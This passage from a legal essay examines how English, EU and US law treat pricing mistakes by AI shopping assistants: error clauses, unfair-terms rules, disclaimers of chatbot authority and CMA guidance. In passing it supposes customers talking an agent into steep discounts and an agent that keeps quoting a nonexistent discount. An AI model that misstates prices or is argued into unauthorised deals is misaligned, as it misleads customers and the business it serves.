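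The model deals with goods that are worth more than the seller realises, and English law leaves the seller to bear the loss from that kind of mistake. But the model's point about silence applies at least as well to a pricing error. It supports releasing the seller when the buyer knew of the error, and gives much less reason to do so when the buyer suspected nothing.

### A law of mistake for consumers

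Most of the sellers who pleaded mistake in the pricing cases were businesses. A shop can use its price list to prove what it meant to charge, but a consumer who misunderstood a clause deep in the terms has no such document, and the company can say it didn't know what he believed.

In *Big Mistake(s)*, Becher and Zarsky (2025) argue that online platforms use existing law to tie users into contracts that suppress their rights and limit the platforms' own duties. They would adapt the defence of mistake so that, in some circumstances, users could void these contracts and get around arbitration clauses and other limits on access to justice. Users could also seek restitution for the data, time and attention they had given the platform, or make it hand over its profits.

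The proposal is about social media and similar services, but it raises a question of fairness for AI sellers. If a shop can cancel a sale because its agent typed £60 instead of £600, a customer who misread the agent's delivery terms can fairly ask for similar treatment.

One objection to a generous rule is that it could make nearly every online contract voidable, because almost nobody reads standard terms. Rasmusen and Ayres call voiding or rewriting a contract for mistake "almost paternalistic", since the court changes terms that the parties expressly agreed. Courts would also struggle to put a price on an hour of somebody's attention, and Becher and Zarsky acknowledge that such things are hard to quantify in law. Garvin's work suggests that a rule for consumers alone would leave out small firms with much the same difficulties. In Britain and the European Union, consumers also have a more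 direct remedy, because a court can strike out an unfair term without asking what the customer believed.

### Reserving a right to cancel

Groebner (2004), in *Oops! The Legal Consequences of and Solutions to Online Pricing Errors*, advised online retailers to avoid being bound to wrong prices by controlling how their contracts form. A dispatch clause does this by delaying the contract until the goods are dispatched. An error clause instead lets the shop cancel any contract that has already formed.

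American law allows for such clauses, since the Restatement lets the parties allocate the risk of a mistake by agreement. An error clause could be even more useful in England, where a seller may have no remedy if his mistake was about his agent rather than a term. His terms could let the shop cancel an order before dispatch if its assistant had no permission to offer the price and the customer could reasonably have realised this. The court would then apply the clause without having to classify the mistake.

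Like a dispatch clause, an error clause must reach the customer before the sale. In *Unfair contract terms* (2026), guidance published in July, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, tells businesses to bring surprising terms to customers' attention during the sales process. For a shop that sells by chat, the safest place for an error clause is therefore in the chat, before the agent names a price.

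The clause must also be fair. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still binds the business. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 has much the same test, though it exempts terms that the parties negotiated individually. The UK Act has no such exemption, so a shop could not avoid the test by having its agent negotiate the clause with the consumer.

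A broad clause letting the seller cancel will probably fail. The CMA's *UTCCRs checklist*, written for the regulations that the 2015 Act replaced, gives "We reserve the right to cancel any order at any time" as an example of an unfair term. The shop would refund the money, but it could cancel any sale it regretted while the customer remained bound. A clause has a better chance if it covers only errors that the customer could have recognised, sets a short deadline for cancelling and promises a full refund. Paying the customer's wasted expenses would also help.

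A shop whose clause fails can still plead mistake, because the general law of contract applies alongside the Act. Similarly, the Californian statute in *Donovan v. RRL Corp* did not take away the car dealer's defence of mistake.

These protections cover only consumers. A sole trader who buys a printer almost entirely for work is unlikely to count as one, as is somebody who buys goods to resell. Hoping to make money from a purchase does not by itself make the buyer a trader, and the shop has to prove that he was one.

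### Saying that the chatbot cannot bind the company

Helms and colleagues recommend that companies state expressly that a chatbot cannot bind them to a contract. They also suggest making customers acknowledge, before using the chatbot, that it may give false information, but they admit that such warnings could defeat the purpose of having one. Hinojosa would not let companies rely on boilerplate disclaimers, particularly if the chatbot is an official customer service channel.

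UK law is closer to Hinojosa's position. The 2015 Act contains what the CMA calls the Grey List, a list of terms that may be unfair but are not automatically so. It includes terms that limit a business's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents, or that make its commitments depend on a particular formality. The EU directive has the same item in its annex. Software is not an agent in the strict legal sense, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to a term such as "nothing our assistant says is binding".

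The mention of formalities creates a risk for shops that want human approval. A shop makes its commitment depend on a formality if its agent says "it's a deal" while the small print makes discounts valid only with a manager's written consent. The shop avoids this if the agent instead says "I'll ask the manager and let you know by noon", because the agent hasn't committed to anything yet.

According to the CMA's guidance, a term denying liability for extra work that staff do for a customer without the company's written agreement is unlikely to be fair. A term is more likely to be fair if it states that staff are not authorised or qualified to do such work and recommends hiring somebody who is. That statement has to be true, so the business may need to make sure its staff know not to do the work.

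A shop could tell customers that its assistant answers questions about furniture and cannot change prices. Customers would then find it hard to believe that the assistant's offer of an 80% discount was real, as long as the assistant does refuse to bargain. A shop that invites customers to haggle cannot honestly use this notice.

The shop could publish a limit on discounts instead, but if customers read that the assistant can take off up to 15%, they will all ask for 15%. To avoid this, the shop could set a looser limit, keeping its real minimum of £500 for the desk secret and announcing only that the assistant can never agree to more than half off. A customer who then got the desk for £60 would know that something had gone wrong.

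### When disowning a price is misleading

The CMA's March guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. Customers must get accurate answers about prices, and price reductions must be genuine. The CMA also wants a person to check the agent's decisions regularly and the business to act quickly when something goes wrong. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), and it contains no example of a customer who talks an agent into a discount.

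The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices, including misleading ones. One honest cancellation is unlikely to break its rules. But suppose a shop advertises "Make our assistant an offer", lets customers spend half an hour agreeing prices, and then cancels every sale that turns out to be unprofitable. The advertisement is misleading because it promises a negotiation that the shop doesn't intend to honour. A shop also misleads customers if it knows its agent keeps quoting a nonexistent discount but leaves the agent running because the quotes bring people to the checkout.

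The CMA considers that using or enforcing an unfair term is likely to be an unfair commercial practice. A clause that lets a shop deny responsibility for its chatbot could therefore cost the shop much more than the bargain it was trying to escape, because the CMA can impose a penalty of up to £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is greater.

Cancelling orders can harm a seller even when it is lawful. Pinsent Masons' *How to protect your site against pricing errors* reports that Kodak at first refused to honour a pricing error on its website. It gave in after legal action by customers and weeks of bad publicity, and made a massive loss. Amazon also got poor publicity when it cancelled orders for handheld computers that it had listed at £7.32 instead of £275.
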